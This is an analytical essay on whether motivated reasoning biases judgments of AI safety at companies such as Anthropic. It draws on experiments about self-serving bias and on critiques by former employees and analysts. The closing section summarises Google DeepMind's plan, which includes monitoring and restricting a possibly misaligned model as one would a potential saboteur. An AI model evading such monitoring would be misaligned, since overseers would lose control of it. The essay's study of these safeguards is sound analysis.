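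A manager's hope that a new model is safe to release might lead them to ask "Is it safe?" rather than "Is it dangerous?" People testing an idea tend to look for things that fit it, even when they have no stake in the answer, so the manager would first remember the tests that went well. If a bad result turned up, the manager would wonder whether the sample was too small or the test badly designed, but would be less likely to question a good result with the same flaws. The manager would end up with a real argument based on facts, without noticing that the opposite hope would have led them to different facts. Kunda thought it possible that a wish only affects which question people ask, and that they then answer it using ordinary habits of thought. The wish might also make them search for longer.

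Experiments support the separate steps. In one that Kunda describes, researchers led some students to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. The first group recalled introverted episodes from their own lives faster than the second. In another, people read about a study of caffeine and a serious disease. When the study found that caffeine made the disease worse, heavy caffeine consumers saw fewer strengths in its methods than light consumers did. When it found that caffeine held the disease back, light consumers were more critical.

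People's beliefs shift only as far as they can justify to themselves. The threatened readers in the caffeine experiment still considered the strong parts of the study strong, though less strong than other readers did. Extraverts who had reason to prefer introversion rated themselves as less extraverted than before, but still as extraverts. Men who expected to go on a date with a woman did not rate her as any more likable when they knew little about her beyond her tastes in things like food and colours. Kunda's explanation is that they had too little information to justify a higher rating.

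Wishes should therefore have most influence where the evidence is plentiful and ambiguous. They can sway a company's judgment of whether the remaining danger is acceptable much more easily than its count of how many attacks got past a filter. People who agree on a number may still differ over what it means. Kunda suggests that someone may regard a 60% chance as slightly likely or as somewhat likely, depending on which they would prefer. In the same way, a person could honestly come to think of a 25% chance of disaster as "not all that high".

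### Learning your side before the facts

By assigning interests at random, experimenters can measure how those interests change people's conclusions on average across a group, though nobody can find out what a particular executive would have concluded with the opposite interests.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) used a dispute from Texas in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Students worked in pairs, one as the plaintiff and one as the defendant, and both read the same case file. Each privately predicted what a judge who had read that file would award, with a small bonus for an accurate guess. The pair then tried to agree on a settlement. Delay cost them both money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's figure applied.

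Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and others learned them only after reading it and predicting the judge's award. When pairs knew their roles first, plaintiffs predicted an award about $18,600 higher than defendants did, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When pairs learned their roles afterward, the gap was about $6,900, and only 6% failed to settle. Their roles could not have caused that smaller gap, because they had made their predictions before learning them.

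Every pair had opposing sides by the time they bargained, so hard bargaining alone cannot explain why one group failed to settle so much more often. The students who already had a side when they read the file seem to have read it differently. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and got largely similar results. In the introduction to their study of law students, Stark and Milyavsky say earlier research found that lawyers, too, tend to make self-serving judgments of fairness when they represent a client.

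Like the students who learned their roles first, employees of an AI company usually know which result their employer would prefer before they see any test data.

### Auditors and hired agents

Auditors are a closer parallel to safety staff because they are paid by the companies whose accounts they check. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes an experiment in which 139 auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms judged five invented cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half imagined that the company in each case had hired them, and half imagined that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

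That difference is modest and barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. But it appeared even though the auditors were only imagining a client and had good reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after a criminal conviction, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The same researchers ran two more experiments, this time with paid members of the public, to find out whether people believe their slanted judgments. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a private valuation, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of a figure from a panel of professors. The bonus gave them a reason to be accurate rather than favor their clients. The panel's figure was $14 million, but sellers'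 agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

Agents on a fixed fee leaned towards their clients about as much as agents whose pay depended on the deal, although the researchers had expected agents with more money at stake to be more biased. In the third experiment, every agent received the same fee regardless of the outcome, and the gap persisted ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Being on someone's side seems to have been enough to shift the agents' private judgment.

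Moore and colleagues suggest a reason. People who say something for money know why they said it, so they have no need to believe it. Someone who takes a side out of loyalty, or because the job requires it, lacks that obvious excuse and finds it more comfortable to conclude that the side is right. If this explanation is correct, critics who look only at executives' shareholdings overlook part of the pressure, because an employee with no shares still has colleagues, a role and past public statements to live up to.

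### Advisers who know they are exaggerating

Companies and professions often respond to a conflict of interest by disclosing it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether this helps. They asked students to estimate the value of coins in six jars. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a figure. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from roughly a metre away and earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The experimenters told only some estimators about this conflict.

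Cain's doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, has the same title as the article and gives the results in detail. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

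Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators discounted the advice more after disclosure, but by less than $2.50, so their errors grew. Some advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and others may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

The coin jars were an awkward test because people tended to undervalue them, and inflated advice was sometimes more accurate. A follow-up in the thesis used the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which participants could judge better. Disclosure again led advisers with a conflict of interest to raise their suggestions, from about $236,000 to $255,000, and it cut the estimators' average earnings per house from $1.37 to $0.87.

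Both experiments are mainly about insincerity. The advisers' private estimates differed little between conditions. In the houses study, the averages all fell between about $200,000 and $204,000. So most advisers knew they were exaggerating, which fits the suggestion that people don't need to believe what they say for money. The disclosure studies are therefore poor evidence that incentives change beliefs, although people often cite them alongside studies that do show this.

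They also do not prove that disclosure always backfires. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results. Cain and Banker think disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A biased adviser who believes the advice does not give people that clue.

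### Drug companies and their own trials

Medicine provides large-scale evidence from outside the laboratory. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report results favouring the product (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

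The sponsored studies were as good as the others at assigning patients at random and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias that these standard checks do not detect. Safety tests by AI companies could have the same problem. If so, an outside review that covers only procedure, like the one Anthropic promises, might miss it.

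It is hard to say how much of this is biased belief. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can affect a trial, including through the research question, the design, the analysis and the choice of results to publish. A company can do any of this cynically, but its scientists can also do most of it in good faith, for instance by comparing the drug with a weak rival because that seems the natural choice. Companies may also pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success.

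The most suggestive finding is that conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). The choice of drug can't explain this, because the comparison is between each study's own data and the conclusions its authors drew. Still, the finding rests on only six papers, and the studies' authors may have known they were overstating their results.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports a similar pattern in newer trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. But successful trials probably attract more citations, and this comparison had no group without industry funding.

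### Could it be unbiased updating?

Much of the classic evidence for motivated reasoning has another explanation. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Both sides found more fault with the study that contradicted them. They may have been protecting an opinion they cherished, but even people who don't care which answer is true should be more suspicious of a result that conflicts with what they already believe.

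To see why, suppose two engineers read a study reporting that a safeguard fails. Both assume that half of all such studies are sound, that a sound study gets the right answer nine times in ten, and that a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. The first engineer began 90% sure that the safeguard works. For her, the probability that a sound study would report failure is

(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18

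and by Bayes' rule the probability that this study is sound is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or about 26%. The second engineer began 90% sure that the safeguard fails. The same calculation gives him 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5), or about 62%. They disagree sharply about the quality of one piece of research, and neither has made a mistake or wanted anything.

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued that the usual experiments on political bias cannot separate what people want to be true from what they already believed, because members of different parties differ in both. Randomly assigning people to read different studies does not solve the problem, since they already hold those beliefs when they start reading. Psychologists had raised this kind of objection in the 1970s.

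Assigning the motive at random solves this problem, because the groups then have no reason to start with different beliefs. This was true of the plaintiffs and defendants in the lawsuit experiment, the two groups of auditors, and the buyers' and sellers' agents. Kunda cites a simpler example, in which people watched a man get a perfect score in a history quiz. Those who expected to have him as a partner thought he was better at history than did those who expected to play against him.

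Another approach is to compare people who have the same beliefs but different stakes. When Kunda had people read that caffeine was dangerous for women, women who consumed a lot of it were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men's consumption made no such difference, although men had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. This evidence is weaker than random assignment because it relies on that assumption. The objection applies fully to the drug trial figures, since sponsors choose what to test and may have had good reasons to expect good results.

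Random assignment does not prove that wishing for an outcome caused the gap, though, because taking someone's side may simply draw attention to the facts on that side. The agents had also read their clients' valuations before giving their own, which could have influenced their figures, although the gap remained after the researchers allowed for this. The distinction matters less to someone judging a safety plan than to psychologists, because either way people reached a conclusion they would not have reached if assigned to the other side.

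### Why honest people can't rule it out

Motivated reasoning shapes a person's belief before they report it. Private messages, a long record and sacrifices can therefore help to show that an executive's belief is real, but they are weak evidence of whether the executive would hold it with different interests.

Asking people to judge their own bias does not help much either. The agents in the valuation experiments admitted to some bias, rating it 4.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 10. But when asked for an amount, the buyers' agents in the first experiment thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, when their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the next experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and 25% were right. People who have reasoned fairly and people who have not will usually both report, truthfully,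 that they tried to be fair, so an observer learns little from the report.

Knowing about the bias is not enough to remove it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, describe a version of the lawsuit experiment in which some students read about the bias before they negotiated. These students came to expect it in their opponents but did not change their own predictions. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case did work, cutting the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%. Similarly, in research on the death penalty, telling people to be objective had no effect, but the double standard disappeared when they considered how they would have judged a study if it had found the opposite.

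Good character is weak evidence for the same reason. A conscientious person tries hard to be objective, but instructing people to be objective failed. Kunda even suspected that caring about accuracy could increase bias in someone who also wants a particular answer, because the extra effort can go into building a better justification, though nobody had properly tested this when she wrote. Character still matters because an honest adviser is less likely to knowingly inflate a figure, as the advisers with the coin jars did, and may be more willing to make the case against the company's plan.

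### From an hour in the laboratory to years in a company

The experiments show that taking a side can change what people privately believe, that this can happen to professionals too, and that people underestimate the effect. There is no good reason to think AI executives are exempt, but how strongly it affects them is a separate question.

The students and agents spent perhaps an hour in their roles, for a few dollars. Pay made no significant difference to private judgment, but sums this small can't show what a fortune in shares would do. Years in a job also give people time to collect arguments, make public commitments and surround themselves with colleagues who agree. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their realising it.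 Field evidence suggests that experience does not prevent this. When teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania named comparable districts for pay talks, the unions picked districts with higher salaries. They may have been bargaining rather than deceiving themselves, an ambiguity that experiments avoid.

Companies also have correctives that the laboratory lacked, such as critics, rivals and the chance to learn from mistakes. Several experiments in Kunda's review found that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their views to others, provided they know this before they see the evidence. But people who answer to someone with a known preference tend to drift towards it, so it matters whether a safety researcher expects questions from a sceptical outsider or from the head of the product team. Feedback can improve forecasts about next month's tests, but it is nearly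 useless for judging whether a plan would prevent a catastrophe that has not happened and may happen only once.

People also choose their employers, whereas experimenters assigned the roles. Someone may join an AI company because they already think its approach is right, in which case the job did not produce the belief.

Finally, an average effect in a group doesn't show whether any one person was affected. If working for the client raises approvals from 21 in 100 to 29, then about 8 of those 29 are due to the role and the other 21 would have happened anyway, assuming the role never turns an approval into a rejection. Someone who sees a single approval can't tell which kind it is. The experimenters could at least measure how far their agents' estimates were from the professors' $14 million, but nobody has an equivalent figure for the risk that remains under a company's safety plan.

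## Signs of motivated reasoning in AI companies, and rival explanations

Experimenters could randomly assign people to play plaintiffs or defendants, but nobody can randomly assign people to work for Anthropic or to criticise it. Outsiders who suspect motivated reasoning at an AI company therefore have to identify the incentives, look for beliefs that fit them, and consider what else could explain the fit.

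### What people at the companies stand to gain

Money is the most visible incentive. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), though its value has since fallen closer to $1 trillion. Employees who hold shares have a reason to think that building more capable models is a good idea. Some outsiders have a weaker version of the same incentive. Carlsmith, a researcher who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in 2025, noted that he already owned stock in other companies that would gain from AI.

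By 2024 some sceptics were arguing that pressure from investors means executives' personal beliefs hardly matter. In their view, frontier models cost so much that only technology giants and very large investors can fund them, and these backers will not spend billions on a model that might be withheld for altruistic reasons. If one company holds back, its backers can take their chips and money to another, so only companies that act like profit-maximisers stay at the frontier. The sceptics' main example was OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and soon had to take him back after Microsoft prepared to hire away the staff. They concluded that companies would keep voluntary safety plans only until the plans became inconvenient.

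This argument predicts what companies will do, and it could be right even if everyone in them reasoned perfectly. It becomes an argument about bias only if employees also learn what the company needs to be true and come to believe it. The evidence for investor pressure is also mixed. A reader of Carlsmith's post wrote that, as they understood it, a trust controlled three of Anthropic's five board seats as of November 2024, so investors could not dismiss Dario Amodei unless a large majority of voting shareholders first changed the trust. In 2026 a director suggested a "charm offensive" about AI's benefits, like those Microsoft and Facebook once ran. Amodei refused because the stakes were "more existential", a person at the meeting told The Information. Anthropic later ran a television commercial showing a row of tombstones. Defenders of the profit explanation can reply that gloom is Anthropic's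 brand, but if their theory explains both cheerful and gloomy advertising, they need to specify in advance what a company under investor pressure would not do.

People also want to think well of themselves. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Ivan Vendrov (2026), who worked at Anthropic about three years ago, describes an organisation that seeks power on condition that it still looks like "the good guys". Vendrov means that employees want to look good to themselves, to one another, to thinkers they admire and even to future historians, not that they put on a show for the public. Vendrov says the company has made serious sacrifices to keep that picture true, and that many employees are wholeheartedly trying to do good. The essay offers one person's impressions, and its scene of the founders deciding to start the company is openly imaginary, but the incentive it describes would also affect employees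 without shares.

A company that believes it is safer than its rivals also has a moral reason to stay ahead of them. This incentive is strongest for the people who care most about the outcome, so hiring altruists does not remove it.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh's explanation of Anthropic centres on that altruistic incentive. He joined the company in October 2024, researched how to train models to operate computers, and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. About three months after leaving, he wrote his former colleagues a letter dated 26 November 2026, which he updated on 1 December.

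He does not doubt his colleagues' sincerity. He thinks Anthropic selects altruistic employees and leaders, and is confident that Amodei is "driven by an immense care for the world". He credits the company with useful alignment research, work on regulation and real sacrifices, including delaying its next pretraining run. He thinks the problem starts with the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. Anyone who accepts this has an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, and can more easily justify compromising on safety to do so. He gradually became disturbed by how strong a reason the company seemed to need before it would risk falling behind.

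Zarkesh thinks this helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do research on capabilities at all, then it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Later it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable. Zarkesh also lists two safety policies that gave way to competition. Anthropic reversed its decision to drop zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps no record of a business customer's data, and removed its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

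Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead. Zarkesh also worries that this gives the company an ongoing reason to think badly of its competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI, because a kinder view would weaken the case for its own acceleration. The same incentive affects individuals, since people who have built their identity around altruism find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. Zarkesh found that possibility harder to dismiss as other companies came to share Anthropic's concerns.

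Zarkesh believes the results have been bad. He thinks Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers better models for distillation (training one model on another's output). He also thinks the company's hawkish views of competitors and China have made cooperation harder.

The former Anthropic researcher had doubts before he left, but says he did not see how far motivated reasoning had affected him until afterwards, because intelligent, well-meaning colleagues shared the same biases. He called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Business Insider* report. He then had hundreds of conversations with employees of other laboratories, people in AI safety and journalists. He now calls his old attitude to Altman "far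 too cynical", according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), and urges his former colleagues to talk to outsiders too. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to Faisal's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (2026).

The distrust of OpenAI did not begin as an excuse for racing. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders neglected safety and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, although some also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Amodei. The distrust has lasted, and when Amodei's message to staff about a dispute with the Pentagon leaked in March 2026, Heath (2026) was struck by its "clear, abject disdain" for Altman. But the disdain may be deserved, and Amodei has worked with Altman,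 while most of Amodei's critics have not. To show bias, Zarkesh needs evidence that the view stayed the same when it should have changed.

In September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky and favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules. In November OpenAI published its perplexity figures, which Zarkesh considers a "true olive branch" because no rival had promised to do the same. Amodei gave them one appreciative sentence in an essay of about 4,000 words. According to Sina Finance's *研究者离职后公开信爆火* (2026), a Chinese article about the letter, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day that, in Zarkesh's view, ignored Anthropic's proposals and its recent sacrifices. Silence about a rival's good deeds may be a sign of bias, in which case both companies show it, or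 it may just be how chief executives write. Zarkesh grants that Amodei could have reasonable doubts about regulating by perplexity, and that OpenAI may prefer a measure that suits its own position.

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which the company sets an example on safety, and competition for staff and customers pushes others to follow. He concedes that the further ahead Anthropic is, the more it influences other companies, but also the more it speeds up the whole field. This concession doesn't show whether he weighs the two effects fairly.

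### Thompson on safety and business

Ben Thompson, a business analyst who writes the newsletter *Stratechery*, starts from Anthropic's commercial decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release to the public. Two months later it released Fable, a version with safeguards. Somebody soon found a way around them, and the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. In response, the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone while it disputed how serious the flaw was. Cynics asked why a company that thought the model so dangerous had released it, and why it was fighting a government that seemed to be doing what the company wanted.

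Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, sympathises with the cynics but doesn't think the danger is invented. He finds it plausible that Mythos is unusually good at exploiting security flaws and that the cautious rollout was justified. He also thinks the release makes sense as business. Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars on leading models, which open-source developers, mostly in China, then imitate and make cheap. If models become interchangeable, the profits will go elsewhere, so the companies need products that customers can't easily replace. Thompson thinks Anthropic is unusual in how it justifies such choices, because its belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, and even to challenge the government.

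A few days earlier, in a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, Thompson had made the same contrast about a decision that cut off would-be competitors, apparently Anthropic's restriction on using Fable 5 to develop frontier AI. Thompson, calling himself "the rational business analyst", saw a hard-nosed business decision, while "true believers" at Anthropic saw a regrettable safety measure that kept the technology in responsible hands. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because it feared helping others build powerful systems without comparable safeguards.

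In Thompson's account, a sincere belief comes first and makes profitable actions feel permissible, while in Zarkesh's, the need to justify racing sustains a belief. Both could happen at once, with each commercial success adding to what people use the belief to justify. If a decision serves safety and profit equally well, we can't tell from it which of them motivated the people who made it. Cases where the two conflict are more useful, such as a safety measure that helps a rival more than it helps Anthropic. Zarkesh expects Anthropic to find it hard to support such a measure and to separate good objections to it from those motivated by competition.

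### Carlsmith's record of his own views

Joe Carlsmith left a long public record of his views before joining Anthropic, which most people who join an AI company don't do. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence at a level of risk that a prudent civilisation would accept. He described the most promising plan he knew as getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem for us. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but was less sure than he wanted to be.

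Carlsmith also described the pressures he expected. He thought an AI company might be an echo chamber and that people absorb the opinions around them, so he planned to stay in touch with people who held different views. He wanted his finances to remain comfortable if he left or his shares lost value. He had negotiated over what he could publish. Anthropic would have to approve writing about his work there, but he could write freely about other subjects if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He knew social pressure could still restrain him, and said he would treat a serious loss of freedom to write as a strong reason to leave.

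Carlsmith refused to promise that he would never move closer to his new colleagues' views, since he had no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. That is reasonable, because a person who rules out learning anything from an employer is also biased. But if he says in two years that the risk is 3%, outsiders will have to work out whether he learned something or adapted to his surroundings. His precautions make adaptation somewhat less likely. The dated record helps more, because other people can compare his later views with it.

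### Bias, selection and learning

Suppose a company's employees view its strategy more favourably than outsiders with similar expertise do, and grow more favourable over time. The job may have biased them. People who already agreed may have joined while doubters stayed away or left (a selection effect). Or employees may have learned something from unreleased models and internal research that outsiders don't see. These explanations lead to different predictions.

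| | Bias | Selection | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views before joining | Less favourable than later | Already favourable | Less favourable than later |
| Views after leaving | Drift back without new evidence | Stay as they were | Stay changed unless new evidence arrives |
| Revisions over time | Individuals mostly move the convenient way, even on unrelated questions | The group's average moves but individuals do not | Individuals move either way, and sometimes at a cost |
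| Errors in earlier forecasts | Lean the way that suits the company | Lean the same way as before joining | Lean neither way |

Selection can change a company's outlook without changing anyone's mind. If 60% of a company's 200 employees think it should not push the frontier, and it hires 4,800 more people of whom only 10% think so, the share of doubters falls to (120 + 480) / 5,000, or 12%, even if nobody leaves. Anthropic has grown in roughly this way. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, Nolan reports, and it now has more than 5,000. Nobody has published the opinions of its successive waves of recruits, so the size of the effect is unknown. Selection cannot easily explain a change in the leaders' views, because Amodei and the other founders were there from the start. If their views of racing changed, they changed through learning or bias.

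Zarkesh's list of strategy changes looks like evidence of bias because every change made it easier to race. Honest learning should produce surprises in both directions, but the exact rule is subtler than that. Suppose an executive is 80% sure that staying at the frontier makes the world safer, and that the next year's evidence has a 0.8 chance of pointing to the truth, whatever the truth is. The probability that the evidence will support her is

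(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68

Suppose an executive is 80% confident that her company's safety plan will work, and a yearly test of the plan gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the plan passes, Bayes' rule raises her confidence to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 94%. If it fails, her confidence should drop to 0.16 / 0.32, or 50%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is the 80% she started with. So an honest executive may report encouraging news in most years, but that news should raise her confidence only a little, and the rarer disappointments should lower it a lot. A critic who only counts how often her confidence rises may see bias where there is none. Stronger evidence of bias would be that bad news never changed anyone's confidence much.

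A run of convenient revisions on a single question is also less surprising than it looks. Suppose again that each year's evidence has an 80% chance of pointing to the true answer, and that the convenient answer starts with even odds of being true. The evidence would then favour the convenient answer four years in a row with probability (0.5 × 0.8⁴) + (0.5 × 0.2⁴), or about 21%. On four unrelated questions the probability would be about 6%. It is higher for a single question because, if the convenient answer is true, each year's evidence is likely to favour it. The strategy changes Zarkesh cites mostly concern one question, whether Anthropic should be at the frontier. His case would be stronger if he could show the same lean in the company's views on China, regulation and how well its own safety methods work.

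He also chose the items on the list, and recent decisions went the other way. Besides delaying its next pretraining run, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and plans to move more than 100 others, according to Sina Finance. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has begun with only 14 days, which someone could read as a sincere first step or as the longest delay it would accept. A company can also change a policy without changing its beliefs. The decision on data retention, for example, might show only that business customers objected.

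Changes of view after leaving a company should be more revealing, and Zarkesh's view changed in the direction that bias predicts. But after leaving he also had hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, which could have corrected an honest mistake about Altman that came from a lack of information. His new peers' opinions may have influenced him too. His diagnosis of motivated reasoning is plausible, but people judge their own biases poorly, whether they admit to them or deny them. A better test would follow several people who left for different jobs and had no unusual access to rival companies.

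Forecasts recorded in advance would help most in telling motivated reasoning from rival explanations. Zarkesh accepts that many of Amodei's predictions about the pace of AI, alignment problems and cyber risk have come true, which is good evidence that Amodei has reasoned well about the danger. But those predictions were neither clearly convenient nor clearly inconvenient for Anthropic's strategy. The more relevant forecast is that Anthropic, by leading, will pull its rivals towards safer behaviour. Zarkesh thinks this has failed because the company alienated the people it wanted to influence. Safety plans have spread rapidly since 2023, which a defender could cite as a sign of Anthropic's influence, but governments and customers wanted such plans too, so the spread proves little by itself. If Anthropic had named in advance the practices it expected OpenAI and Google to copy, and by when,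 outsiders could now check whether the forecast was right.

### How much former employees can tell

Zarkesh remarks that few people leave Anthropic, and fewer publish their reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, wrote in early 2026 that he and the organisation had both repeatedly struggled to act on their values. VKTR reported his departure alongside those of Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, who left to start something new, and the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro, who joined OpenAI. Readers hear much more about Sharma's doubts than about what the other three thought of Anthropic's strategy.

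Sharma, Zarkesh, Vendrov and Jacob Coxon are four public critics from a company of thousands, and they chose to speak out. Contented leavers have little reason to write open letters, discontented ones may prefer silence, and current employees who disagree may face limits on what they can publish. The four also describe different problems. Coxon thinks Anthropic is acting irresponsibly, Zarkesh sees sincere people misjudging their rivals, Vendrov sees an organisation seeking power, and Sharma describes a struggle to act on values, which need not involve any false belief. Their accounts help explain how bias could work inside the company, but not how common it is. An anonymous survey of staff, with the same questions on arrival, each year and after departure, would measure that much better.

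### The same test for critics

Nate Soares asks whether it changes the morality of building a dangerous technology "if you get paid billions of dollars along the way". Critics seldom earn anything like that, but a modest salary and a cause may be enough to bias them, since the agents in the valuation experiments leaned towards their clients even when paid a fixed fee. If the companies' approach turned out to be safe, Soares would have to admit that much of his advice had been wrong, and the nonprofit that employs him to oppose the race might struggle to raise money.

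Other critics have interests of their own. Steven Adler, who used to research safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". He co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies and would matter less if people trusted the companies' own benchmarks. Thompson sells business analysis, so he probably notices business motives first. Zarkesh gave up a good position at one of the world's most valuable companies, so he has a strong reason to believe leaving was right, and his later conversations made him more sure of it.

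The critics could still be right, and selection and learning could also explain their views. People who already fear superintelligence apply to work at nonprofits that oppose it, and some of them have studied the subject for decades. The same tests apply to critics as to companies. A critic who predicted that no leading company would slow down voluntarily should have become less confident when Anthropic announced its delay. A critic who dismisses every sacrifice as publicity is reasoning like an executive who dismisses every warning as alarmism.

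Carlsmith's case shows how hard it is to find a neutral baseline for detecting bias. His published views are a good baseline for Anthropic, but he formed them over nearly seven years at a grant-maker, on a team whose hypotheses he recalls as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The team tried to write so that readers who distrusted it could check its reasoning. That is a real safeguard, but if his estimate of the danger falls at Anthropic, he may be acquiring a bias there or losing one he picked up at the grant-maker.

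## What has to be true for a plan to work, and what reviewers have found

Even if outsiders could tell whether Carlsmith became more or less biased at Anthropic, they still wouldn't know whether the company's safety plan would work. To judge that, they can treat a plan as a claim that its safeguards will keep the risk down if certain things are true about AI and the people who build it. They can then list those conditions, estimate how likely each one is to hold, and work out what happens to the safeguards if it doesn't.

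Companies usually leave most of the conditions unstated. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the paper Ruthenis commented on, is an exception. It states five assumptions, gives evidence for each, and explains how each shaped the plan.

### The assumptions behind Google DeepMind's plan

Shah and colleagues plan for AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. To prevent misuse, they would test models for dangerous abilities and keep the wrong people from accessing them. To prevent harm from misalignment, they would first try to train a model that pursues the intended goals. In case that fails, they would also limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee who might be a saboteur.

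Much of this relies on amplified oversight. People struggle to judge the work of a system more capable than they are, so they use AI to help. For example, one copy of a model might point out flaws in another copy's answer while a person decides which copy is right.

| Assumption | What Google DeepMind builds on it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Developers keep using today's methods, which apply learning and search to huge amounts of data and computing power | Safeguards that fit into current ways of training models | If progress stalls, there is less danger to guard against. If new methods take over, many of the safeguards no longer fit. |
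| AI will not stop improving at human level | Amplified oversight | People could supervise the models without so much help. |
| Very capable AI may arrive by 2030, but nobody knows when | Measures that developers can apply at short notice | The plan neglects slower research that might have given stronger guarantees. |
| AI may greatly speed up AI research | AI doing a growing share of safety research | People have more time to find and fix problems. |
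| Abilities grow without large jumps, relative to computing power and research effort | Testing and correcting safeguards as models improve, and postponing work on superintelligence | A model could outgrow its safeguards before anyone tests them. |

If Google DeepMind were wrong about whether AI will stop at human level, when powerful AI will arrive, or whether progress will accelerate, it would mostly waste effort or miss opportunities, because in each case it prepares for the more dangerous possibility. A new way of building AI or a large jump in ability would be a much bigger problem for its plan. Shah and colleagues concede that they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach if new methods replaced the current ones.

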